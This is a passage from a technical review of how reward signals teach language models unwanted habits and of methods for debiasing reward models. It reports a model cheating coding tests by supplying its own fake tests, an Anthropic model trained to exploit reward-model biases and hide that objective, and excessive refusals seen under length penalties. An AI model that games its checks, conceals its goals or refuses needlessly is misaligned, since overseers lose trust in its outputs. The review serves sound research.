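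OpenAI also hasn't said what kind of reward this was. As andreea points out, it could have been a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or something else. Mother Jones attributes the playful style's success to human evaluators, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention any. The case therefore documents how the score affected the text, but not the texts and labels the score was learned from, if it was learned at all.

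### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. The exact solution given earlier treats each prompt separately, so by that formula the reward would have left all other answers unchanged. But a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made for one can affect the others.

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the share of answers mentioning them rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it would rise from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is likely, but a second reward that favored such language everywhere would produce the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish the two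 explanations, but OpenAI hasn't described one.

The increases varied much more between personalities in actual use than during training. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) instead reports a 3.2% fall under the default. Whichever figure is right, the default changed far less than Nerdy did. These figures compare finished models in real conversations, so they don't contradict OpenAI's measurements during training, but they suggest that the personality prompt strongly affected how often users saw the habit.

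### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes answers with creature words more common, and some of the model's answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating written answers. The newly trained model uses the words more readily. Removing the reward is then not enough, because the model can still learn the habit from those examples.

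OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It didn't say how many of the examples a model had written, or how much of the increase came from the feedback loop and how much from the original reward.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy was withdrawn. When OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession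 may be hilarious* reports.

Employees had noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there never to mention goblins or the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to restore the goblin references.

OpenAI gave percentage increases without absolute rates and reported no measurements after the fix, and andreea criticizes both omissions. She also notes that the investigation started with complaints about overfamiliarity, and that OpenAI never reported whether anything besides the creature words had increased. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI caught this habit only because a simple word search could find it. If a reward changed a model's formatting, or how confident it sounds,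 the change might spread just as far without anyone noticing. The essay suggests that such cases are common but gives no data on how common.

### An outside test of how the habit spreads

Researchers outside OpenAI have since recreated part of the goblin case. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on answers that all mentioned goblins, then counted the mentions under different system prompts. Some runs used these answers only with a persona prompt, such as one describing a competitive character. Other runs first trained the models on goblin answers with no system prompt.

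| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under a persona prompt hardly affected answers under other prompts. After the earlier training, it raised the rate of mentions under those prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The researchers also used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the persona. Without the earlier training, the habit again appeared mostly under the persona prompt, where the rate of mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

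This suggests that the Nerdy reward might have spread less if the model hadn't already been inclined to mention goblins in ordinary answers, which is where the loop through fine-tuning data could matter. But these models learned by imitation. The researchers also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model could pass coding tasks by supplying its own fake test. They trained it under a single system prompt, and by the end it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a different prompt that told it not to. The flaw was in the grading program, so no learned score was involved, but the rewarded habit spread to other prompts even though the model had no earlier training in it.

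Zhao and colleagues then tested a KL penalty that holds the model close to its original behavior only when there is no system prompt. They trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the coding experiment, it nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but kept less of the gain. In the goblin case, a penalty like this might have kept the habit within the Nerdy personality, though it would not have corrected the reward.

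### A model trained to exploit described biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a known flaw so that four teams could practice finding it, whereas OpenAI had to work backward from a habit to its cause. The Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on artificial documents about the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit most of those biases and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with the public model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

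The documents described 52 biases. According to them, for example, reward models prefer numbers with decimals, recipes that contain chocolate, and answers about sports that ask for the user's favorite team. The researchers used one bias, against admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behavior, to teach the model concealment. They trained the model on 46 of the other 51 and held out five.

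For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, four of them under instructions to maximize a reward model's score. Another language model judged how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited, and the researchers used that number as the reward. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. They tried to remove every example that involved a held-out bias.

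After this training, the model also exploited the held-out biases more often, although it had only been trained on text describing them and had never been rewarded for using them. One of its answers said that July has "31.0 days". If real chatbots generalize this way, removing known biases from a reward may not stop a model from exploiting others it has learned about.

The result depended on the training method. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the model could have used a held-out bias and didn't, and that imitating these examples taught it to avoid such biases. DPO compares pairs of answers, and in these cases both answers usually lack the held-out bias, so the comparison doesn't train the model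 to avoid it.

The researchers also tested biases that the model had never read about in training. They showed it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models prefer a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. Llama followed these preferences only slightly more when the article attributed them to reward models than to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the difference could be due to chance. For the original Claude model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

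This setup favored exploitation much more than ordinary training does. The model had read explicit descriptions of the biases, and many of the answers it trained on had been generated with instructions to exploit them. In the goblin case, as far as OpenAI's explanation shows, nobody had told the model what the reward favored. The experiment shows that a model can generalize from some reward errors to others, but not how often this happens without such help.

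Before the concealment training, the model often admitted under questioning that it was exploiting reward models, but afterward it almost never did. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active when the model used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. The same feature also responded to technical and scientific text in the original Llama, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditing team to the hidden objective.

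## Training a classifier or reward model to ignore spurious cues

OpenAI could drop the reward that favored goblins because it was also withdrawing the Nerdy personality. Developers still need a reward for helpfulness, so researchers have looked for ways to train classifiers and reward models that depend less on spurious cues. Most of these methods change either the training examples or the loss.

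### Resampling the training texts

An early example involves control codes, words such as "short" or "long" that a developer places before the input to tell a generator what to write. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to write short or long headlines for news articles. In their data, longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and headline length also varied by topic and news outlet. The generator learned to base headline length partly on the article. It followed the code 89.6% of the time when the code matched the original headline's length, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't.

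Their first repair resamples the training data, giving each example a weight of

1 / P(attribute | context)

If 80% of long articles have long headlines, each of those articles gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each long article with a short headline gets 1/0.2 = 5, so the two groups count equally. Resampling reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting headline length from the article from 80% to 52% on the training data, which is close to chance. But the generator followed the code only slightly more often, with accuracy rising from 78.0% to 79.0% on a test set balanced between short and long headlines. Resampling also repeats the rare examples many times, which encourages memorization, and it gives high weights to mislabeled examples, because a wrong label often makes an example look rare.

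The other repair, FAST, did better, raising the figure to 82.5%. The trained generator writes a headline of the opposite length for every article, a filter discards the faulty ones, and the researchers retrain on the old and new headlines.

A length filter only has to count characters. For search advertisements, where the code specified a selling point such as price or location, the filter was a classifier, and the same classifier graded the finished generator. Measured by the classifier, the generator followed the code 80.5% of the time, up from 68.1%. Measured by professional judges, the rate rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, an increase about half as large. Some of the gain measured by the classifier may therefore come from text that suits the classifier without following the code.

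FAST assumes that every attribute is possible in every context. The researchers point out that this assumption fails for summaries of peer reviews, where asking for a sentence about the authors' rebuttal may lead the generator to invent a rebuttal.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured reward models' preferences for jargon, vagueness and other features, and also tried to remove those preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The labels stayed the same, so in these pairs the feature appeared only in the rejected answer. They then continued training the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied.

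Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average disagreement over all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a generator.

The results are mixed because the answer with the feature always loses in the new pairs, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature when the aim may be to make it irrelevant. A penalty suits jargon, which the raters disliked, but not lists, which they liked. In the original data, lists won about 655 of every 1,000 pairs in which only one answer was a list. Adding about 310 pairs in which the list loses would even the count, and adding more would put lists at a disadvantage. This count ignores other differences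 between the answers, but it shows that the right number of new pairs depends on how much the feature should matter.

### Crome: rewriting the qualities that should matter

Counterfactual retraining requires a list of unwanted features. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to do without one by listing the wanted qualities instead. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

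1. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers and names five qualities that matter for that question.
2. For each quality, Gemini writes a version of the chosen answer that is worse in that respect and a version of the rejected answer that is better. It tries to leave everything else alone.
3. The program attaches an unrelated question to pairs of old and new answers and labels each pair a tie.
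4. It discards new pairs on which an ordinary reward model already comes close to the right label.

One of the resulting training triples looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A request for a table with two possible causes of global warming |
| Better answer | The original table, which explains that greenhouse gases trap heat |
| Worse answer | A similar table, in which the gases "make the sky brighter" |

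Here Gemini lowered the accuracy. In step 3, the same two answers might reappear under a question about poaching an egg. Both are useless there, so neither should score higher, whatever its length or layout.

The loss has one term for each kind of pair:

L = −Σ ln σ(r_better − r_worse) + λ · Σ −½ [ln σ(r₁ − r₂) + ln σ(r₂ − r₁)]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry probability. The second sum covers the ties. Each contributes 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2, so training pulls them together.

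The ties don't strictly rule out a surface bias. A reward model could check whether an answer is relevant, give all irrelevant answers the same score, and still favor lists among the relevant ones. The researchers also tried a more direct approach, tying an answer to its paraphrase. This worked better than using no ties, but other kinds of tie did better on both main benchmarks. Paraphrasing can also accidentally change the content.

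These accuracies are for reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B that take two answers together as input and pick one. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data. reWordBench alters the examples in RewardBench in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as adding typos or quotation marks.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
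| Held-out pairs from the training collection | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% in the version that scores answers one at a time, but a developer who looked only at held-out pairs would have rejected it.

Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-N but did not train a generator with reinforcement learning. Crome slowed, but did not stop, the rise in compliance with harmful requests under stronger optimization. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the selected answers' compliance rate rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model.

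The method also relies on Gemini to recognize quality. According to the original answer about global warming, cleared land reflects less sunlight, but it usually reflects more. Gemini's notes on accuracy don't mention the mistake, and several of the rewritten answers repeat it.

### Matching a feature's estimated effect

Other repairs change the training objective. Bansal and Sharma, who discussed ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews, argue that a classifier should give such a feature neither more nor less weight than it deserves. They write the loss as

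L = L_label + λ · average over features of (f(text with feature) − f(text without it) − τ)²

where f is the classifier's output and τ is the feature's estimated effect on the label when the rest of the text stays the same. If adding "8/10" should raise the probability of a positive label by 0.3 and the classifier raises it by 0.8, the penalty is 0.25.

τ is hard to estimate because a classifier trained on the data may already rely on the feature too much, which would skew any estimate based on how its output changes when the feature is added. Bansal and Sharma therefore correct the estimate using the classifier's errors, and give more weight to texts in which the feature is unexpected. For example, a comment that contains "kill" but no other violent language gets more weight than one full of violent language. They tested this with an artificial word whose true effect on the label was 50 percentage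 points. In one setting, the uncorrected estimate was off by 17 points on average and the corrected one by 1.5.

For their classifiers, they used a variant that is easier to train. It adds or removes the feature in copies of the training texts and changes the labels as often as τ implies. The hardest film reviews were negative ones that contained a rating of 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. An ordinary classifier got 5.8% of these right, and the new one got 15.3%. Setting τ to zero, so that the rating should have no effect, raised the figure to 33.3%. Overall accuracy was about 89% in all three cases. The researchers measured only classification. A generator steered by the improved classifier could probably still raise its score by adding "8/10" to a negative review.

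### CausalRM: dividing the internal representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate useful information from spurious cues inside the reward model. In their causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, the prompt and answer determine two groups of factors, one relevant to quality and the other irrelevant, such as length. In an ordinary reward model, both groups have arrows to the reward, and their method, CausalRM, is meant to remove the arrow from the irrelevant group.

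An encoder turns the language model's internal state into two lists of numbers, one for each group, and the reward depends only on the relevant list. The loss is

L = L_pref + λ₁ K_rel + λ₂ K_irr + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
- K_rel and K_irr are KL penalties that limit how much information each list can hold.
- L_rec measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the original internal state from the two lists, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
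- L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a small network that tries to predict the preferred answer from the irrelevant list. The adversary learns to lower this loss, while the encoder learns to raise it.

Unlike most of the methods above, this one was tested by training generators with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each reward model ranked two solutions to a math problem correctly, and how often the generator trained with it reached the right answer. The problems come from the same sources as the training data.

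| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Generator's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM compresses the internal state without dividing it, and GoalRM trains the state to distinguish good answers from bad ones. InfoRM's ranking accuracy was less than two points below the ordinary reward model's, yet the generator trained with it ended up far worse than before training. Small differences in ranking accuracy are therefore poor predictors of what will happen under optimization. In dialogue, CausalRM's generator won 54.8% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's and lost 12.1%, as judged by a language model.

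Yang and colleagues also added a spurious cue to the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with clean training, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

This result is better than the loss would suggest. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. The adversary could easily have used such a cue, so the loss pushes it out of the irrelevant list and, if anything, into the relevant one. The formula doesn't distinguish a cause of quality from a feature that merely predicts the label. The experiment shows that CausalRM relied on the phrase less than the other models did, but it doesn't show why.

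### Predicting the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt to decide what is relevant. In their causal graph, an answer depends on the intention behind the prompt and on artifacts unrelated to the prompt, such as wordiness or flattery. They want the reward to depend more on the intention.

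They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. For each of 20,000 prompts it sees four answers, most of them by different language models. What the four have in common is mainly the prompt's content, while their styles should roughly cancel out. The decoder's squared error s is low when the answer reflects the prompt well. With c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one, the loss for a pair becomes

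L = −ln σ((r_c − r_r) + k · (s_c − s_r))

If the chosen answer fits the prompt better and the second part equals −0.5, the reward gap has to be 0.5 wider to reach the same loss. In the ideal case, the trained reward equals the ordinary reward minus k · s, so k sets how strongly the reward penalizes straying from the prompt.

In tests on 300 pairs, the decoder gave the chosen answer a lower error than a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. It gave the chosen answer a lower error than the rejected one only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the error adds information the human labels lack. But they also justify the method by saying that chosen answers usually reflect the prompt's intention better, which this result does little to support.

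Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues also used the reward model for best-of-N selection. The selected answers were shorter and won more often after a correction for length. Selecting among finished answers is a milder test of the reward model than reinforcement learning.

The method needs an exception for safety. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon may reveal little about the question, so its error is high even when refusing is right. The researchers switch off the extra term when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a set amount. By contrast, an answer that mostly repeats the question should have a low error, which a generator might learn to exploit.

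### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 25 reward models often ranked different summaries highest, tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished texts. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they helped more when their models were built on separately pretrained language models than when the models differed only in the last stage of training.

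Ensembles of reward models did not end reward hacking, because in several cases all the members made similar errors. Averaging can't remove an error that every member shares. Suppose five reward models each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the others, and each also adds 0.5 for a stock phrase. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.22 but leaves the bonus at 0.5. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bonus either, since all five scores include it.

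Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same spurious cues. If annotators marked down African American English, every member can learn to do so, and their agreement would make the mistaken scores look reliable.

### New labels for the steered model's texts

Developers can also collect new labels as the generator changes. They sample texts from the steered generator, have people compare them, retrain the reward model with these comparisons added to its training data, and continue steering. Gao and colleagues suspected that overoptimization happens because the generator's texts become unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the new labels address this cause.

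The Sudoku experiment described earlier shows how quickly this could work. About 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. Because steering had made a rare error common, someone who checked 1,000 of these grids would find at least 700 invalid ones ending in 7, more than the 500 mislabeled grids that had caused the problem.

A Sudoku has a definite answer, but human comparisons depend on what people prefer. If people prefer assertive answers even when those answers are wrong, new comparisons will repeat the mistake. Each round of labels also covers only the texts that the previous reward model encouraged, so the labels lag behind the generator.

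### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces the question "Which answer is better?" with a list of criteria. A language model rates the answer on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the ratings becomes the reward. Crome uses its lists of answer qualities only to plan rewrites, but the list for the global warming question would also work as a rubric: accuracy 30%, completeness 25%, clarity 20%, format 15% and conciseness 10%.

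A rubric makes the developer's priorities visible, but the judge can still rate an answer wrongly. Suppose the rubric weights completeness at 0.25 and conciseness at 0.10, and padding an answer raises the judge's completeness rating by 2 points out of 10 and lowers its conciseness rating by 4. The total score rises by 0.25 × 2 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.1, even though the rubric includes conciseness.

Language models have such biases when they act as judges. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattery, as described earlier, and disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. Those judges were choosing between whole answers. Scoring each criterion separately might reduce the problem, but a judge that favors vague wording could still give it high marks for completeness.

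### Deciding which features are spurious

Preference data can't show which features of an answer should affect its score. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this is partly because an ordinary reward model learns how preferences vary across the collected answers, not how a preference would change if someone altered an answer.

The paper proposes assigning answer templates at random, so that format doesn't depend on content. If a coin toss decides whether an answer appears as a list or as prose, lists are no longer associated with better content, and a difference in ratings between the two formats measures the effect of the list itself. The paper proposes using the templates to isolate the effect of quality, but that would work only if format itself didn't affect ratings, which is doubtful.

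Even a perfect experiment would leave a decision to make. Bansal and Sharma estimated how much single words raise the probability that annotators label a comment toxic:

| Word | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| "gay" | 22.3 points |
| "racist" | 14.6 points |
| "black" | 12.9 points |
| "guys" | 0.1 points |

The researchers consider a high value reasonable for "racist" but think the values for "gay" and "black" may reflect annotator bias. The estimates for "racist" and "black" are nearly the same, so this judgment depends on knowing what the words mean. A classifier trained to match these estimates would keep the bias, so the researchers let the developer set τ to zero for fairness.

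Whether a cue is spurious can also change from one prompt to the next. Format counted as a quality in the global warming example because the user had asked for a table, but the same table might be decoration in response to another question. If annotators rate the same message lower when it is in African American English, a randomized experiment will correctly find that the dialect lowers the rating. A developer would keep that effect in a reward model meant to predict ratings but remove it from one meant to measure helpfulness.

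## Subtracting a known bias and testing what replaces it

Crome, CausalRM and similar methods train a reward model to rely less on spurious cues. A developer with a finished reward model can instead correct its scores, for example by subtracting points for length. Such corrections take little compute and usually reduce the bias they target. But a generator steered by the corrected scores may also change in unintended ways that the usual tests of a reward model don't detect.

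### A fixed charge per token

With r for the reward model's score and n for the number of tokens in the answer, the simplest correction is

corrected score = r − λ · n / 100

At λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another has to score 2 points higher to come out even.

The formula needs no data, but it fits only if each additional token raises the score by the same amount. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference data rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend after that.

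Suppose length adds 1 point to an answer's score over the first 100 tokens, 0.3 over the next 100 and nothing beyond. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens exactly cancels the bonus of a 100-token answer. A 400-token answer gets a bonus of 1.3 and a penalty of 4, so it ends up 2.7 points behind only because it is long.

In 2024, Ryan Park and three co-authors added a length penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO). According to Lamparth and colleagues, the answers became shorter. But at one setting of β, the share of Reddit summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Park's team said this drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each setting had only one training run.

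### Fitting a length curve

Post-hoc reward calibration, a 2025 method by Zeyu Huang and four co-authors, replaces the fixed charge with a curve:

corrected score = r − γ · m(n)

Here m(n) is the typical score of answers about n tokens long, and γ is normally 1. To estimate m(n), the program fits a line to the scores of the answers closest to n tokens long and takes the line's value at n. The corrected score measures how far an answer's score is above or below the typical score for its length. For example, if a 300-token answer scores 2.4 and m(300) is 2.0, the corrected score is 0.4.

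According to a summary by Lamparth and colleagues, RewardBench accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and generators trained by DPO on the calibrated scores gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate compared with those trained on the original scores. Length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a generator wins after a statistical correction for the judge's own preference for length.

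The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers really are better on average, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes it.

Zhao and colleagues also fit a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting it. A small neural network receives only an answer's length and learns to predict the score. With r̂ for this prediction, the reward model continues training on

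L = L_BT + | ρ(r, r̂) |

where L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and ρ is the correlation between the actual and predicted scores. The two networks take turns, eight training steps each, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes. The researchers decided against also pushing the scores as far as possible from the predictions, because the reward model could do that endlessly by inflating its scores.

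The larger reward model's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.2% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 58.7% to 67.4% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% because people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, which made length a useful cue.

The generated text improved somewhat despite the lower accuracy. When the retrained reward model chose the best of eight answers, average length fell from 170 to 146 tokens, and the length-controlled win rate against the starting generator rose from 70.3% to 72.8%. With DPO, that win rate rose from 68.1% to 70.2% for the larger generator, but only from 73.7% to 73.8% for the smaller one. The researchers gave no margins of error. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in a later version of the paper, the length-controlled win rate rose in all seven reported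 settings and accuracy changed by less than a point.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers in some cases, such as when they ask for detail. Forcing the correlation between length and reward to zero would then remove part of what the reward model should measure.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* applies the correction to the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers h from which the model computes its score. To find out how the state represents length, the researchers ran the reward model on padded and concise versions of the same correct math solutions. They subtracted the average state for the concise versions from the average for the padded ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p, which they call a probe. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

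h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

At α = 1, nothing remains along p. In many reward models the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, w · h, and the correction then amounts to

corrected score = r − α · (p · h) · (w · p)

The amount subtracted depends on the reward model's internal signal for length, not on a token count. If the reward model favors length, w · p is positive and long answers lose points. Several newer reward models penalize length, which makes w · p negative, so long answers gain points.

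On *RewardBench 2*, the rank correlation between score and length moved in both directions, as intended. It fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa reward model and rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had too often ranked short wrong solutions above long correct ones. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points.

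They built a second probe from pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". After they removed the probe's direction, every reward model scored direct answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on those it had ranked incorrectly. This is the desired pattern, and the reward models evidently contained the information for it before the removal.

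A third test shows that the effect depends on the strength α. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred label matched its own accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1, because the model's preference for confident labels was partly justified and the probe removed the justified part too.

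The method didn't work for sycophancy. The researchers also found that one length probe may not suit every kind of text. They built their first length probe from math solutions but made a new one for choosing among answers to general requests.

### Shorter answers, more confidence and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a generator is trained with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, by reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and applying the fixed penalty per token. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and trained every run for 600 steps on the same set of chatbot prompts.

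Afterward the researchers measured several things besides length. They had the model answer trivia questions from TriviaQA in its own words and state a probability that each answer was right. They also gave it multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In the sycophancy test, a user challenged the model's answer, and the researchers counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
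|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correct on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the control runs, at λ = 0, reinforcement learning without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked.

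Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a random correct answer came with higher confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The sycophancy results did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which the penalty reduces one bias and optimization increases another. Hedging plausibly links the two biases here. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which lowers the score by 0.72 points at λ = 8, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Dropping the phrase raises the corrected score for both reasons.

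The name overstates the role of confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the model's factual answers in some other way, and confidence did not fall along with accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's scores depended on stated confidence during training, or whether the penalized models declined to answer more often.

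At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs evidently differed a good deal. The interval still lies entirely below the one for λ = 0, which starts at 0.53. At λ = 4, the changes are small enough that they could be noise. The experiment covers one generator, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Miao and others (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three language models, using a different reward model, and found a different side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalized generators still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. Miao's team gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

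### Why a penalty on length can change confidence

By the Σw/β formula given earlier, a reward on one feature also moves every feature that correlates with it. With all features in standard deviations, a length penalty of strength λ changes the average of a feature by

change = −(correlation of the feature with length) · λ / β

Suppose λ/β = 2 and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.3, so shorter answers tend to be more confident. The changes are

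length: −1 × 2 = −2

confidence: −(−0.3) × 2 = +0.6

If correctness has a correlation of 0.2 with length, correctness falls by 0.4. This happens even if neither the penalty nor the reward model gives any weight to confidence. The generator produces more of the short answers it already had some tendency to write, and those are more confident and less often correct. The formula does not include a fixed amount of optimization pressure that has to go somewhere, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the pressure as being redirected. If length were unrelated to everything else, the penalty would change only length.

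The relevant correlations are among the reference model's own answers to a prompt, and they may differ between models. Lamparth and colleagues looked for one such correlation in 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after the researchers accounted for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore make such answers more common.

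This evidence is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers measured sycophancy by a separately requested verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable connection with length. The length penalty in their own experiment also didn't significantly increase sycophancy, although that experiment tested whether the model gave in to a challenge, not whether it endorsed bad behavior.

### Four outcomes that look the same in an audit

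Developers usually check a corrected reward model on audit data. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot in general show whether the bias was removed, moved elsewhere, or overcorrected, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit text.

The proof relies on an example, given here with slightly different numbers. Suppose a learned score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only quality matters. A correction removes length from the sum. In the audit data the three features are unrelated, so the corrected score is uncorrelated with length and correlates more strongly with quality than the original score did.

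Four developers now use this same corrected score at β = 1, each with a different reference model. The reference models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table compares each result with that of steering by the uncorrected score:
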